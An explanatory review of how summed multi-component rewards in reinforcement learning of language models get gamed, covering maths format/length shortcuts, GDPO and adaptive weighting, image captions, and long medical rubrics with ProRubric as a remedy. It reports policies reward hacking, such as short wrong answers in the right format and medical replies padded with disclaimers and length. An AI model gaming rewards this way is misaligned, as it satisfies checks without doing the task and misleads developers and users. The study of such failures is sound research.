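Chemistry has a well-documented case of a summed score that is easy to raise. logP measures how a compound divides between octanol, an oily alcohol, and water. Researchers often test molecule generators on penalised logP, which subtracts one penalty for molecules that are hard to synthesise and another for large rings. *Multi-view deep learning based molecule design and structural optimization* (2022) explains that plain logP favours large rings and long-chain alkanes (simple chains of carbon and hydrogen), and that the penalties were meant to correct this. The top-scoring molecules in that paper were still long-chain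 alkanes.

A plain carbon chain has no ring to penalise and is presumably not very hard to make, so the penalties do little to offset the logP gained from each extra carbon. *Graph Convolutional Policy Network for Goal-Directed Molecular Graph Generation* (2018) notes that the score's range is unbounded.

Other generators produced much the same solution. *Will More Expressive Graph Neural Networks do Better on Generative Tasks?* (2023) reports that its highest-scoring molecules "only contain a long chain of carbons". *Guiding Deep Molecular Optimization with Genetic Exploration* (2020) reports chains of sulphur, and points to similar molecules from reinforcement learning, genetic algorithms and a third optimisation method. The cause is therefore more likely to be the score than any one way of optimising it.

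Limiting the size of the molecules greatly reduces the scores. *Molecule Design by Latent Prompt Transformer* (2024) reports that the best molecule from MARS, a generator with no length limit, scored 45.0, while two generators with a limit reached 7.98 and 11.8.

Compensation only partly explains this. The score has no term for whether a molecule resembles a plausible drug, and logP itself comes from a model fitted to known compounds, which may be inaccurate for molecules this strange. Staying close to known compounds seems to help. *Realistic molecule optimization on a learned graph manifold* (2021) found that most generators had learned to repeat one pattern, but that JT-VAE, an older generator, and the paper's own models produced more reasonable molecules. JT-VAE's best score in the 2024 comparison was 5.30, the lowest of the four, even though it had no length limit.

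## What happens when an easy component is added to a hard one?

Mathematics is a good test of the argument that training raises the cheapest component first, because a program can check the answers and a right answer is much harder to produce than a tidy one. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, with GRPO on 10,000 maths problems. The reward was the sum of three equally weighted scores:

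- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 if it doesn't.
- Format is 1 if the response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block, with nothing outside them, and 0 otherwise.
- Length is 1 for up to 2,800 tokens, then falls to 0 at 3,000 tokens, where generation stops.

Between training steps 35 and 40, the total score rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The format and length scores together must therefore have risen from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their maximum of 2. The responses also became much shorter. The policy had learned to write short, wrong answers in the right format, which earn two points out of three.

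The researchers then tested the policy on three sets of competition problems, of which AIME is the hardest. Training raised the mean of the three scores from 45.97 to 75.35 out of 100 but lowered accuracy from 55.92 to 37.53. On AIME alone, accuracy fell from 26.04 to 6.77.

Format and length measured almost the same thing in this experiment. A response that reaches the 3,000-token limit scores zero for length, and usually for format too, because it stops before closing its answer block. The trained policy averaged 94.36 on format and 94.18 on length. About two-thirds of the total weight therefore rewarded finishing before the limit and in the correct format.

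The same reward raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base from 8.49% of the test problems to 15.87%, while its format score rose to 97.80, but this model started with much less accuracy to lose. Yuan and colleagues report no run with accuracy as the only reward, so something else about the training may have caused part of Qwen's drop in accuracy. But the drop came just as format and length rose sharply, which points to the shortcut.

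### Normalising each reward separately

Part of the trouble may come from how GRPO turns totals into advantages. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Nvidia, gives an example with two pass-or-fail rewards and two responses to each prompt. The totals are 0 and 1 in one group and 0 and 2 in another, so the better response earned one reward in the first group and both in the second. GRPO gives it the same advantage in both groups, because the size of the gap between totals makes no difference in a group of two.

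Their method, GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), normalises each reward within the group first and adds the results afterwards.

| Totals | First reward | Second reward | Better response, GRPO | Better response, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | +0.71 | 0.71 + 0 = +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | +0.71 | 0.71 + 0.71 = +1.41 |

Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which gives 0.71 and 1.41. The population version used in the earlier examples would give 1 and 2. GDPO then rescales all the advantages in a training batch together, which keeps their overall size stable and preserves the two-to-one ratio.

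In these small groups, GDPO changes only how hard training pushes, but in larger groups it can also change which response gets the strongest push. Suppose one response in a group of eight is right but badly formatted, four are wrong but well formatted, and three are both wrong and badly formatted.

| Response | Number in group | Total | GRPO advantage | GDPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, badly formatted | 1 | 1 | +0.77 | +1.65 |
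| Wrong, well formatted | 4 | 1 | +0.77 | +0.62 |
| Wrong, badly formatted | 3 | 0 | −1.29 | −1.38 |

GRPO treats the right answer and the four well-formatted wrong ones alike. GDPO favours the right answer because it divides each score by that score's spread within the group. Only one answer is right, so accuracy has a smaller spread than format and counts for more after the division. If right answers were common and good formatting rare, GDPO would favour formatting instead.

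GDPO doesn't remove every tie. If each response in a group of three earns exactly one of two equally weighted rewards, one reward is high exactly where the other is low, so the two normalised scores cancel and every advantage is zero. Liu and colleagues describe such a group and say that GDPO would give non-zero advantages there, but that would require unequal weights.

*MO-GRPO* (2025) had already found that GRPO's advantages give more weight to rewards with high variance, and had proposed reweighting the rewards by their variances. A simpler idea is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues tried this on tool calling, in which a model picks a software function and fills in its parameters. Over five runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, 76% of responses had the correct format with GRPO, 81% with GDPO and 0% with GRPO without the division. Correctness in that task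 is scored from −3 to 3 and format only from 0 to 1, so prompts on which correctness varied probably outweighed those on which only format did.

### When a lower weight changes little

In their maths experiments, Liu and colleagues gave one reward for a correct answer and another for a response of no more than 4,000 tokens. They trained several models for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level problems. With DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both GRPO and GDPO, and correctness dropped as the length reward rose. Correctness then recovered further with GDPO than with GRPO, where it began to fall again after about 400 steps.

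The larger DeepSeek-R1-7B got 55.4% of AIME answers right before training, but 85.6% of its responses were over the length limit. Training with GRPO cut the over-long share to 2.1% and accuracy to 50.2%, while GDPO cut them to 0.2% and 53.1%. GDPO slightly raised accuracy on the other four tests, so accuracy fell only on the hardest problems, where long reasoning presumably helps most.

An obvious response is to lower the weight on length. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and tried four weights for length. The table gives AIME accuracy, with the share of over-long responses in brackets. The last two columns show the results with a gated version of the length reward.

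| Length weight | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, gated | GDPO, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 53.3% (29.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |
| 0.75 | 51.2% (2.5%) | 54.4% (1.5%) | 55.5% (38.3%) | 56.0% (31.9%) |
| 0.50 | 52.1% (2.3%) | 53.8% (0.8%) | 56.5% (43.8%) | 57.7% (32.1%) |
| 0.25 | 53.3% (4.9%) | 54.7% (3.9%) | 56.8% (51.2%) | 57.7% (32.8%) |

Without the gate, halving the weight changed the share of over-long responses by 0.2 percentage points with GRPO and 0.6 with GDPO. Accuracy rose by 1.9 and 0.7 points respectively, which are small gains on a test of 30 problems. The policies didn't write noticeably more over-long responses until the weight reached 0.25, and even then more than 95% of responses stayed within the limit.

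GRPO's normalisation helps explain this. If all 16 responses to a hard problem are wrong, their total scores differ only because of the length score. Reducing the length weight then only rescales the totals, which leaves the advantages unchanged. The weight matters only in groups that contain both right and wrong answers. GDPO applies the weights after normalising within the group, so a lower length weight reduces the pressure towards brevity even when every answer is wrong. But accuracy provides no opposing pressure in such a group, so weak pressure may still be enough to shorten the responses.

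### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

With a gate, an answer gets the length reward only if it is correct. If both weights are 1, a short correct answer scores 2, a long correct one scores 1, and a wrong one scores 0. Without the gate, a long correct answer and a short wrong one would both score 1. When every answer in a group is wrong, the gate also prevents the shorter ones from being favored, because all the totals are zero.

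With GDPO and a length weight of 1, the gate raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the untrained model's 55.4%. The share of over-long responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. A designer who needs every response to fit in 4,000 tokens might prefer the version without the gate.

The gate's effect on accuracy depended on the length weight and the training method. At a length weight of 0.25, the gate raised average accuracy across all five tests by 1.8 points with GRPO and 1.9 with GDPO. Switching from GRPO to GDPO added only 0.5 points without the gate and 0.6 with it. At a length weight of 1, the gate added 1.6 points with GDPO and nothing with GRPO.

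Liu and colleagues also conclude that weights have more predictable effects once the gate is in place. The GRPO results support this, because each cut in the weight produced more over-long responses. But with GDPO, nearly all of the change on AIME came when the weight was cut from 1 to 0.75, and the two further cuts had almost no effect.

One coding experiment tested the effect of adding an easy component without a gate. One policy was trained on the share of test cases its programs passed and a gated length reward. Another also got a reward whenever its program ran without errors, which a wrong program can easily do. With GDPO, the extra reward reduced the share of programs with errors on all four test sets, but it also lowered the pass rate on all four, with the largest drop from 48.4% to 45.1%. With GRPO, the pass rate rose on three of the four, so the extra reward didn't consistently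 hurt it.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of annotated training logs, recommends gating secondary rewards behind correctness after four GDPO variants failed to beat a gated baseline. The logs are weak evidence against GDPO because one of the four runs was unstable and another ran out of memory.

### Weights that change during training

A designer could also let the weights respond to how training is going. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, proposed two rules for this, both of which first put the rewards on a common scale. The inverse rule divides each component's preset weight by its running average score, so weak components count for more. The delta rule favours components whose average has recently risen most, on the theory that they still have room to grow. (Both rules add a bonus for components that the algorithm has sampled less often.)

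The gains were modest in the researchers' own test of answering questions with citations. With Llama-3-8B, the inverse rule raised the mean of fluency, correctness and citation quality from 48.71 with fixed equal weights to 49.15, while the delta rule lowered it to 47.68.

Yuan and colleagues' method, Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), multiplies three signals for each component. With the settings they used for maths, these are:

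shortfall = softplus(5 × (mean of all components − mean of this component))

volatility = 1 + (standard deviation / mean)

progress = softplus(−5 × latest change in the mean)

Softplus(x) is ln(1 + eˣ), a smooth function that is close to 0 when x is very negative and close to x when x is large. The first signal is high for a component that lags behind the others, the second for one whose scores vary a lot, and the third for one that has stopped improving or is getting worse. AMRP rescales the products so that the weights average 1, and updates the weights at every training step using running averages.

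Suppose accuracy averages 0.2, while format and length both average 0.9. All the scores are pass-or-fail, and none of the averages is changing.

| Component | Mean | Shortfall | Volatility | Progress | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.2 | 2.43 | 3.00 | 0.69 | 5.04 | 2.73 |
| Format | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.33 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Length | 0.9 | 0.27 | 1.33 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

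A short, well-formatted wrong answer now scores 0.27 instead of 2, and a correct answer that fails on both format and length scores 2.73 instead of 1. Yuan and colleagues compared AMRP against fixed weights and both DRBO rules, again on Qwen3-4B.

| Method | Accuracy | Format | Length | Mean of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
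| DRBO, inverse rule | 43.52 | 97.03 | 96.91 | 79.15 |
| DRBO, delta rule | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Both DRBO rules beat fixed weights on all three components. The policy trained with fixed weights therefore missed a better trade-off between accuracy and the other components, even as measured by the equally weighted total it was trained on. This supports Yuan and colleagues' claim that early gains on easy components can trap a policy, but the evidence comes from single runs.

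AMRP had the highest accuracy and was the only method in the table to beat the untrained model's accuracy, but its mean across the three scores was the lowest of the four trained policies. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer reasoning, so more responses reached the 3,000-token limit and lost their format and length points. On AIME, the format score was only 42.71. Fixed weights would have been the better choice for a designer who valued the three components equally.

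Training with GDPO and fixed equal weights gave an accuracy of 52.54, far above GRPO's 37.53 but still below the untrained model's. Adding AMRP to GDPO raised accuracy to 57.24, which is less than AMRP achieved with plain GRPO.

AMRP's exact lead is uncertain, because Yuan and colleagues tried 12 settings and the one in their main comparison had the highest accuracy on the same tests. The others ranged from 54.45 to 59.09, and two fell below the untrained model. Removing the progress signal lowered AIME accuracy from 31.98 to 22.81, which is surprising because the signal is so weak. If accuracy in one batch were 0.2 below its running average, the signal for accuracy would rise by only about 7%. Some of these differences are probably noise, but even the weakest setting beat fixed weights with GRPO by nearly 17 points.

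The pattern also appeared outside mathematics, with citations as the easy component. Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer questions from supplied passages. On ELI5, a set of questions that need long explanations, training with fixed weights raised the citation score from 38.87 to 71.71 but lowered correctness from 21.67 to 14.83. One response cited the passage containing the name the question asked for, but described a government department instead of giving the name. With AMRP, the citation score reached 76.98 and correctness 65.33. The same automatic checks were used for the reward and the test, so some of that gain may come from answers that suit the checks without being better.

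AMRP made little difference when the components rose together. When Qwen3-4B was trained on ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, its mean score was 79.50 with AMRP and 78.92 with fixed weights.

### What happens to the designer's priorities

When an algorithm sets the weights, it's unclear what happens to a designer's preference for counting accuracy twice as much as format. Yuan and colleagues tested this with weights of 1.5 for accuracy and 0.75 each for format and length. Used as fixed weights, these raised accuracy from 37.53 to 45.92. AMRP can also apply them as constant multipliers on its own weights, and this version reached 60.19. AMRP had reached 60.72 with equal priorities, so the preference for accuracy made no visible difference, although the researchers present the result as evidence that priorities and adaptive weights complement each other.

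The designer's priorities have little effect because the formula multiplies them by weights that already heavily favor accuracy. In the example above, AMRP had given accuracy a weight of 2.73 out of a possible 3, and the priorities raise this only to 2.86. A designer with the opposite preference would also have little influence. With priorities of 0.5 for accuracy and 1.25 each for format and length, accuracy would still get a weight of 2.40 and format 0.30. The policy would train on a reward in which accuracy counts eight times as much as format, although the designer wanted format to count two and a half times as much as accuracy.

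AMRP suits this maths task because the component that lags is also the most important one, but the method doesn't guarantee that this will be true of other tasks. The shortfall signal compares raw averages, so a component that is hard to score well on keeps a high weight regardless of its importance. If the research-summary reward had a format check so strict that few responses passed, AMRP would shift weight from accuracy to format.

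This reversal has occurred in tool calling. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) found in *SAW* that correctness levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until then. Their method weights each component by its standard deviation divided by its mean, so weight then shifted to format. This was useful because the model had little left to learn from the correctness reward. Accuracy rose only slightly, from 32.55% to 33.53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO and from 36.27% to 36.35% for a 3-billion-parameter one.

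He and colleagues also explain why GDPO alone doesn't solve the problem of a component that has levelled off. In their example, GDPO's division turns leftover noise of ±0.05 in one reward into ±1.41, almost as large as the ±1.73 from a reward that still carries information. The noise then reverses the order of two responses.

*SAW* applies the designer's priorities as a separate multiplier, so they don't distort its estimate of which component is still informative, but that estimate can still outweigh them. The weight is proportional to the ratio of a score's standard deviation to its mean. For a pass-or-fail score, this ratio is 0.33 when 90% of responses pass and 3 when 10% do. If 90% of responses pass on accuracy and 10% pass on format, format gets nine times the weight of accuracy. Even if the designer gives accuracy twice the priority, format still gets 4.5 times the weight.

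Chen and colleagues' tests of unequal priorities had mixed results. With the inverse rule, doubling the preset weight on the score for recognising names and other entities in shopping queries raised that score from 33.20 to 44.64, and the average over eight tasks rose too. In the citation task, they set priorities of 1 (the lowest) for fluency, 2 for correctness and 3 for citations, but with the delta rule fluency rose by 9.00 points and citation quality by only 1.17. The delta rule can even reverse a priority, because it multiplies the preset weight by the sum of the component's recent gain and the sampling bonus. If that sum is negative, a higher priority produces a lower weight.

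*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers separate methods for designers who have stated preferences and for those who have none. One of the methods sets the weights using each reward's gradient, the change to the policy that would increase that reward. It gave accuracy and clarity more weight than conciseness, which the researchers attribute partly to accuracy being harder to learn. When He and colleagues ran this method with two rewards, each training step took about 2.6 to 2.9 times as long, while their own method added less than 3%.

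### Image captions

In image captioning, each component can limit gaming of the others. Ye and colleagues reward a caption for precision (the share of its statements that are true of the image), recall (how much of a reference caption it covers) and language (clarity, fluency and coherence). A policy can raise precision by writing very little, or recall by listing everything. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with the three components weighted equally, then removed one part of the method at a time.

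The evaluation used three tests. DCScore measures correctness and completeness, CaptionQA measures how well a caption supports answering questions without the image, and CapArena compares captions head to head.

| Version | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Full method | 52.0 | 75.0 | −12.0 | 203 |
| Rewards summed before normalising | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
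| No precision reward | 41.2 | 73.6 | −13.8 | 163 |
| No recall reward | 51.8 | 74.9 | −19.3 | 152 |
| No language reward | 53.4 | 76.3 | −51.0 | 375 |

Summing the rewards before normalising, as plain GRPO does, made the captions worse than the untrained model's on all three tests. The captions also became shorter, which suggests that the policy avoided mistakes by leaving things out. Normalising each reward separately, with the same components, improved the results on every test.

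Without the language reward, captions grew to almost three times their original length. They did better on the two tests of content, DCScore and CaptionQA, but much worse in head-to-head comparisons. A secondary component can therefore be worth having even when it competes with the main one. Designers who looked only at the content tests would have concluded that the language reward did harm.

Ye and colleagues also use a gate, but it depends on length instead of correctness. A caption earns the language reward only if it is between half and twice as long as the reference caption. With an upper limit alone, set at three times the reference length, captions shrank to an average length of 80. With the same upper limit and a lower limit of one-half, they averaged 313. DCScore rose from 39.4 to 54.0, but the CapArena score fell from −31.0 to −62.7. The thresholds of a gate thus involve the same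 kind of trade-off as weights. (CapArena scores are noisy, though. Two entries for what appears to be the same configuration differ by 7 points.)

To count toward precision, a statement must be true of the image and must also describe something a person could point to in it. When Ye and colleagues removed the second requirement, the policy padded its captions with remarks about balance, harmony and the "enduring beauty of nature". DCScore was then 39.2 and CapArena −85.7, both worse than before training. Changing the weights would not have stopped the judge from counting such remarks.

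For their main results, the researchers gave the smallest weight, 0.1, to precision, which is the closest of the three scores to accuracy. They gave recall and language 0.3 each. They chose these weights because they worked better in practice. Compared with equal weights, these weights raised the CapArena score from −12.0 to −3.8 but lowered DCScore from 52.0 to 50.8.

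## What happens when a long checklist is summed?

The maths and captioning rewards had three components each, but a rubric for a single medical question can have 30 criteria, which gives a policy many more ways to make up for failing an important one. Two papers from May and September 2026 report experiments with long medical rubrics in which rubric scores rose while other measures of quality fell. The researchers disagree about the cause. Mahmoud and colleagues blame the criteria, which mostly reward content and seldom penalise faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* traces most of the decline to adding the criterion scores together.

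Designers should write better criteria if they accept the first explanation, or keep the criteria and combine them differently if they accept the second. Both teams took their medical prompts from RubricHub, a public dataset with rubrics written by language models.

### A strong judge and a worse policy

Mahmoud and colleagues asked whether a policy can game a rubric even when the judge applies it well. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical prompts with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, which agreed with a panel of three stronger models on 92% of criteria. The panel compared the trained policy's responses with the untrained model's on 500 prompts. It preferred the trained policy's responses on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when it did not.

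The panel also rated the responses from 1 to 7 on several qualities, again without the rubric.

| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. (With a weaker training judge, the overall rating fell about twice as far.)

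However, the panel had instructions to count false claims and to score a response listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. That standard is sensible for medical advice, but it describes the trained policy's faults fairly closely, and judges with plainer instructions might have preferred the untrained model less often.

### Criteria that ask for more

To find out what the rubrics reward, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model sort 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence criteria made up 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, and the model could not classify the rest. The table gives each type's share of the weight and how far responses satisfied it before and after training.

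| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Clear style or formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

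The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can attach to almost any medical response. Specific statements have nearly six times as much weight in total but improved by only about a third as much. We would expect roughly this result if training favours components that are easy to satisfy, although the table doesn't measure how hard each type was to learn.

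Absence criteria are harder to write, and Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that because there are so few of them, the policy is rewarded for writing more and seldom penalized. They followed the same prompts through training and found that the presence score rose with response length (a correlation of 0.53), the number of claims (0.44) and the number of false claims (0.20), but did not correlate with the share of claims that were false. The extra errors therefore seem to come mainly from making more claims. Absence scores did not correlate with length.

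The researchers call this evidence correlational. They trained each configuration only once and never deliberately varied the balance of presence and absence criteria.

Their second test doesn't fill the gap either. They ran the same policy on HealthBench, where absence criteria carry 22.5% of the weight in the physicians' rubrics. The overall rating fell by only 0.24, and the researchers describe the smaller effects as consistent with the more balanced rubrics. But the policy had trained on RubricHub, and the judges who gave these ratings saw no rubric, so the balance of HealthBench's rubrics can't have affected the policy or the judges. The difference in prompts is a likelier reason for the smaller drop.

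### The same criteria without the sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the kind of experiment that was missing, although it changed the rule for combining scores, not the balance of criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO for 300 steps, three times for each reward, and scored the trained models on two measures from HealthBench. Coverage is the score on the criteria written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on the physicians' consensus criteria, which the researchers kept out of training.

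Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Most of the drop in appropriateness came early; in a repeat of the runs, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Qwen3-8B's appropriateness fell even further, from 62.5 to 29.5.

One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion requires any emergency referral to be brief and direct enough not to distract the parent from seeking care.

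The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave these scores. On HealthBench's set of physician verdicts, it did nearly as well as the average physician (0.62 against 0.65), though it was weaker on criteria about complex responses. Models judging without a rubric also preferred the untrained model in medicine. The untrained model won 66% of the pairs that DeepSeek-V4-Pro decided and 94% of those that GPT-5.6-luna decided.

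The researchers then changed one part of the training at a time.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria in conjunctive groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one holistic rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
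| Weighted sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

In the conjunctive version, the judge saw the original criteria word for word, sorted into a few groups, and a group earned credit only if all its criteria were met. This recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. The three runs varied considerably, from 31.9 to 38.8, but even the worst scored higher than the best run that used the sum (28.4). A single holistic rating recovered nearly 40% of the loss. Coverage rose with both changes. Both also recovered a large part of the loss at 8 billion parameters.

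Halving the length limit made the answers 42% shorter but barely changed their appropriateness scores, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. However, even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the control provides little evidence of what much shorter answers would have scored.

The new weights did not improve appropriateness either. The reweighting tripled the weight of critical criteria, removed criteria that concerned formatting or duplicated others, and slightly penalized recommending a needless test. But critical criteria were only 13.5% of all criteria. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, tripling would have given the critical ones about 38% of the positive weight, so most of the points would still have come from other criteria. The control rules out a moderate change of weights as a fix, but a drastic one might still work.

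A stronger penalty for drifting from the untrained model restored appropriateness to 49.3, but coverage rose only to 28.4. The researchers conclude that the penalty works by stopping the policy from learning. Weaker penalties lowered coverage and left appropriateness about the same.

RubricHub also supplies example responses, each the best of six by rubric score. A model trained only to copy them did surprisingly well on appropriateness, scoring 66.3, above the untrained model. Its coverage was about the same as ProRubric's. So a response can score high on a rubric and also be appropriate, at least when the rubric is used to choose among six finished responses rather than to guide hundreds of training steps. Copying made the model worse in other areas, including a drop of 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

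### How ProRubric groups the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a remedy called ProRubric. Before training, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding where the patient should go. It rewrites each group as one short description and adds up the criteria's weights to get the group's weight. During training, the judge reads the whole response and returns one verdict per group.

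A patient in one training prompt has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria with a total weight of 233. It gives 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for stating that the pain followed a car accident, which the patient has just said. ProRubric turns the 32 criteria into four groups:

| Group | Weight |
|---|---|
| Recognising a possible emergency | 59 |
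| Explaining the possible causes | 118 |
| Describing the examination and tests | 36 |
| Communicating clearly | 20 |

Each group's description ends with a failure clause, which states what makes a response fail that group regardless of its other content. For example, a response fails the emergency group if it presents the situation as non-urgent. In a sum, by contrast, the policy can offset a negative weight by adding content that earns points. Removing the explicit failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, so they account for only a small part of ProRubric's advantage over the sum.

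Grouping changes what one criterion is worth. Let pᵢ be the probability that the policy satisfies criterion i. If the criteria hold independently of one another, the gain in expected reward for each unit of increase in pᵢ is

(weight of the group / total weight) × (the product of pⱼ over the other criteria in the group)

Suppose the criterion about warning signs belongs to the emergency group. In a plain sum, its rate is its share of the weight, 10/233 or 0.043. In the group, its rate is the group's share of the weight, 59/233, times how often the policy meets all the other criteria in the group. If that happens 10% of the time, the rate is 0.025. If it happens 90% of the time, the rate is 0.228, so the policy gains much more from meeting this criterion when it usually meets the others.

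(The independence assumption is unrealistic, since a response that recognises an emergency will probably list its warning signs too. It affects the exact figures more than the direction of the incentive.)

The drawback is that a policy that almost never completes a group of criteria gets no guidance from it. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one description, about two-thirds of the GRPO groups had identical rewards for every response, so the policy learned nothing from them. Appropriateness matched ProRubric's, but coverage was 1.5 points lower.

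All-or-nothing scoring wasn't essential. A version that graded each group from 0 to 3 scored 36.3 on appropriateness and 35.1 on coverage, so the researchers don't claim that all-or-nothing scoring is better. In all the successful versions, no criterion earns its own reward.

### Why ProRubric stays below the untrained model

ProRubric's result of 36.8 is 10.8 points better than the summed reward's and 17.3 points worse than the untrained model's. The researchers present this as a trade-off, because the untrained model's cautious answers miss most of the case-specific criteria. In response to "My baby has a fever", the ProRubric-trained model wrote 5,277 characters and met both physicians' criteria.

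ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. In the car-accident example, a response that fails the emergency group can still get 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. Explaining possible causes is worth the most points, which also encourages a long answer. ProRubric's average response was more than three times as long as the untrained model's, and the researchers say that the policy loses less because more of the added text is substantive.

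The judges without a rubric disagreed about whether the training had helped. The untrained model won 33% of decided pairs against ProRubric when DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged, and 80% when GPT-5.6-luna did. The evidence that ProRubric beats the plain sum is stronger. When both policies had to answer within 2,048 tokens, ProRubric won 83% of decided pairs in medicine.

### Writing improved

The researchers also trained separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. To compare domains, they scored responses to 200 prompts in each on the same four general criteria: whether the response deals with the main request first, adapts to the user's situation, leaves out unhelpful material, and separates established claims from uncertain ones.

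| Domain | Untrained score | Change with the sum | Change with ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes part of this pattern to what the rubrics reward. When the researchers edited existing answers and scored them again, the medical rubrics gave credit for merely naming a relevant item, while the science rubrics, which require things like a worked derivation, did not. But the rubrics in all four domains rewarded correct material that nobody had requested. A medical policy could therefore pad its answers with either brief mentions or substantive material, but only substantive padding would work for a science policy.

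Writing doesn't fit this explanation, because its rubrics also rewarded unrequested material and its score still rose. The researchers leave the question open, but suggest that writing policies may work new material into the text instead of appending it. A simpler possibility is that people who ask for a story often welcome a longer one. The science rubrics also average only 7.5 criteria and include negative weights, while those in the other domains have 27 to 32 criteria, all with positive weights. Four domains are too few to separate the effect of the subject from that of the rubric.

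A lower score on these four criteria doesn't always mean a worse answer. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained policy when they saw no rubric. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because the added completeness outweighed the extra length, while GPT-5.6-luna mostly preferred the untrained model. Medicine is the only one of the four domains where every measure except coverage suggests that training made the answers worse.

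### A larger medical model

The Korean company NAVER faced the same choice with KMed-31B, a 31-billion-parameter medical model announced in November 2026. It trained one of the model's components on simulated consultations, once with a weighted sum of the criteria and once with a holistic rating against the same rubric. It tested both versions on HealthBench Hard, a difficult subset of HealthBench, and on HealthBench Professional, which contains conversations with clinicians. The adjusted scores deduct points for length.

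| Reward | Hard, raw | Hard, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 56.19 | 3.82 | 68.30 | 44.57 |
| Holistic rating | 50.50 | 31.94 | 64.07 | 53.45 |

Training with the sum gave higher raw scores than training with the holistic rating on both measures, but lower adjusted scores. By the end of training, responses met 89.6% of the positive criteria with the sum and 72.9% with the holistic rating, but those trained with the sum were about twice as long. The scores on HealthBench Hard imply average lengths of about 8,700 characters with the sum and 4,400 with the holistic rating.

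How bad this is depends on the size of the length penalty. HealthBench Hard deducts 7.84 points per 1,000 extra characters, and the holistic rating would come out ahead with any penalty above about 1.3 points. Neither the raw nor the adjusted score shows whether the extra text was wrong or merely long.

The developers suggest that a judge giving one overall rating eventually stops raising it as a response meets more criteria, whereas a sum increases with each additional criterion met. They adopted the overall rating, which loses some of the legibility that Shan and Shao see as an advantage of separate scores.

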